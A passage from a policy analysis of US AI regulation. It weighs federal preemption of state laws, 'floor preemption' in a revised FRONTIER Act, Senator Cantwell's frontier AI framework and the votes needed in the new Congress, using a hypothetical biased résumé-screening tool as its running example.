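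Colorado's new act will require the software company to tell the retail chain about its résumé tool's known limitations and harmful uses. The company might argue that section 9(b) cancels this requirement because it imposes a new risk-transparency obligation on an AI developer. A court could well rule that Congress meant only frontier developers, but the chain would have to wait for that ruling and might not get the information in the meantime.

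On 19 November, the same day as the SAFE AI outline, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Colorado's rule would then be much safer from preemption, since a federal law that requires nothing about bias can hardly be more protective on that subject.

A federal floor is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours, but only if someone is injured, while the federal law requires them within 72 hours regardless of injury. Congress would have to decide whether courts should compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

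Industry groups want one national standard instead. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, warns that states could define AI products differently and that the cost would fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He gives the example of online safety, where some states require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they can use to do so. Conflicting state rules are a real problem for a small supplier like the one that sells the résumé tool, but less so for frontier developers, which are few and rich and already follow similar laws in three states.

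CCIA's chief economist also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of letting states regulate a handful of frontier developers.

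Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, suggested at the same event as Schruers that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep subjects such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, would have Congress match the strongest state protections, which would leave little need to override state laws. Fiefia's division suits the two-law approach well, but his list doesn't mention discrimination, which the federal government has policed since the 1960s and is now policing less.

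Civil-rights leaders have been defending state law. Damon Hewitt's essay in a Leadership Conference collection is titled "Why State Law is Critical to Holding Tech Companies Accountable and Protecting Civil Rights". Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues also complain about lost attention in *Our Tech, Our Future*, from the same collection. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes there that discussion of AI is almost entirely about profits and the race for global dominance. She doesn't blame frontier-safety advocates, and many of them would agree with her. But Congress could neglect hiring just as easily if it were preoccupied with rogue agents instead of beating China.

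### What the new Congress could pass

From January, House Democrats will be able to pass almost anything they agree on. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they will need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

A veto is quite possible. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier bill Fiefia had written, and the bill then did not pass the Senate. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, as the FRONTIER Act would. In March, the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump has since signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies, so he may accept some federal rules.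 He probably would not accept rules that leave stricter state laws in force.

That makes Republican support for a floor valuable. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not signed on to her changes. Maloy, however, praised the SAFE AI outline for leaving Utah and other states room to set their own safeguards. Crowell & Moring expects opportunities for bipartisan legislation but thinks divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain.

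Senator Maria Cantwell, who could again chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has come closest to covering both automated decisions and advanced AI risk in one plan. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, her October framework would have NIST write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm and would have independent auditors check that developers meet them before release. It also calls for human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and for a way to challenge decisions.

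Under the framework, the woman whom the résumé tool rejected would gain a right to object. But MeriTalk's account mentions no requirement that the chain compare older women's scores with anyone else's, so the framework keeps less of S. 2164 than it first appears to.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* praises the plan's reliance on NIST, whose guidance is usually voluntary and flexible, but regrets that the plan doesn't address differing state laws. Cato may be too optimistic about NIST's role, because a standard isn't voluntary in any useful sense if an auditor must check compliance with it before a developer can release a model.

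Committee politics also favour separate bills. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. S. 2164 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, while Jacobs's sectoral bill went to the House committees on the judiciary and on government oversight. Without a special panel, nobody in the House would be responsible for combining the committees' work into one bill.

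Supporters of the civil-rights bills will have the most influence before a frontier law passes. With 56 Democrats in the Senate, a frontier bill would need another Republican vote for each Democrat who refuses to support it. A few senators could therefore demand a vote on S. 2164, or at least a clause that clearly protects state discrimination laws. The clause would be much easier to get, because the frontier bill's Republican supporters would have to give up far less.
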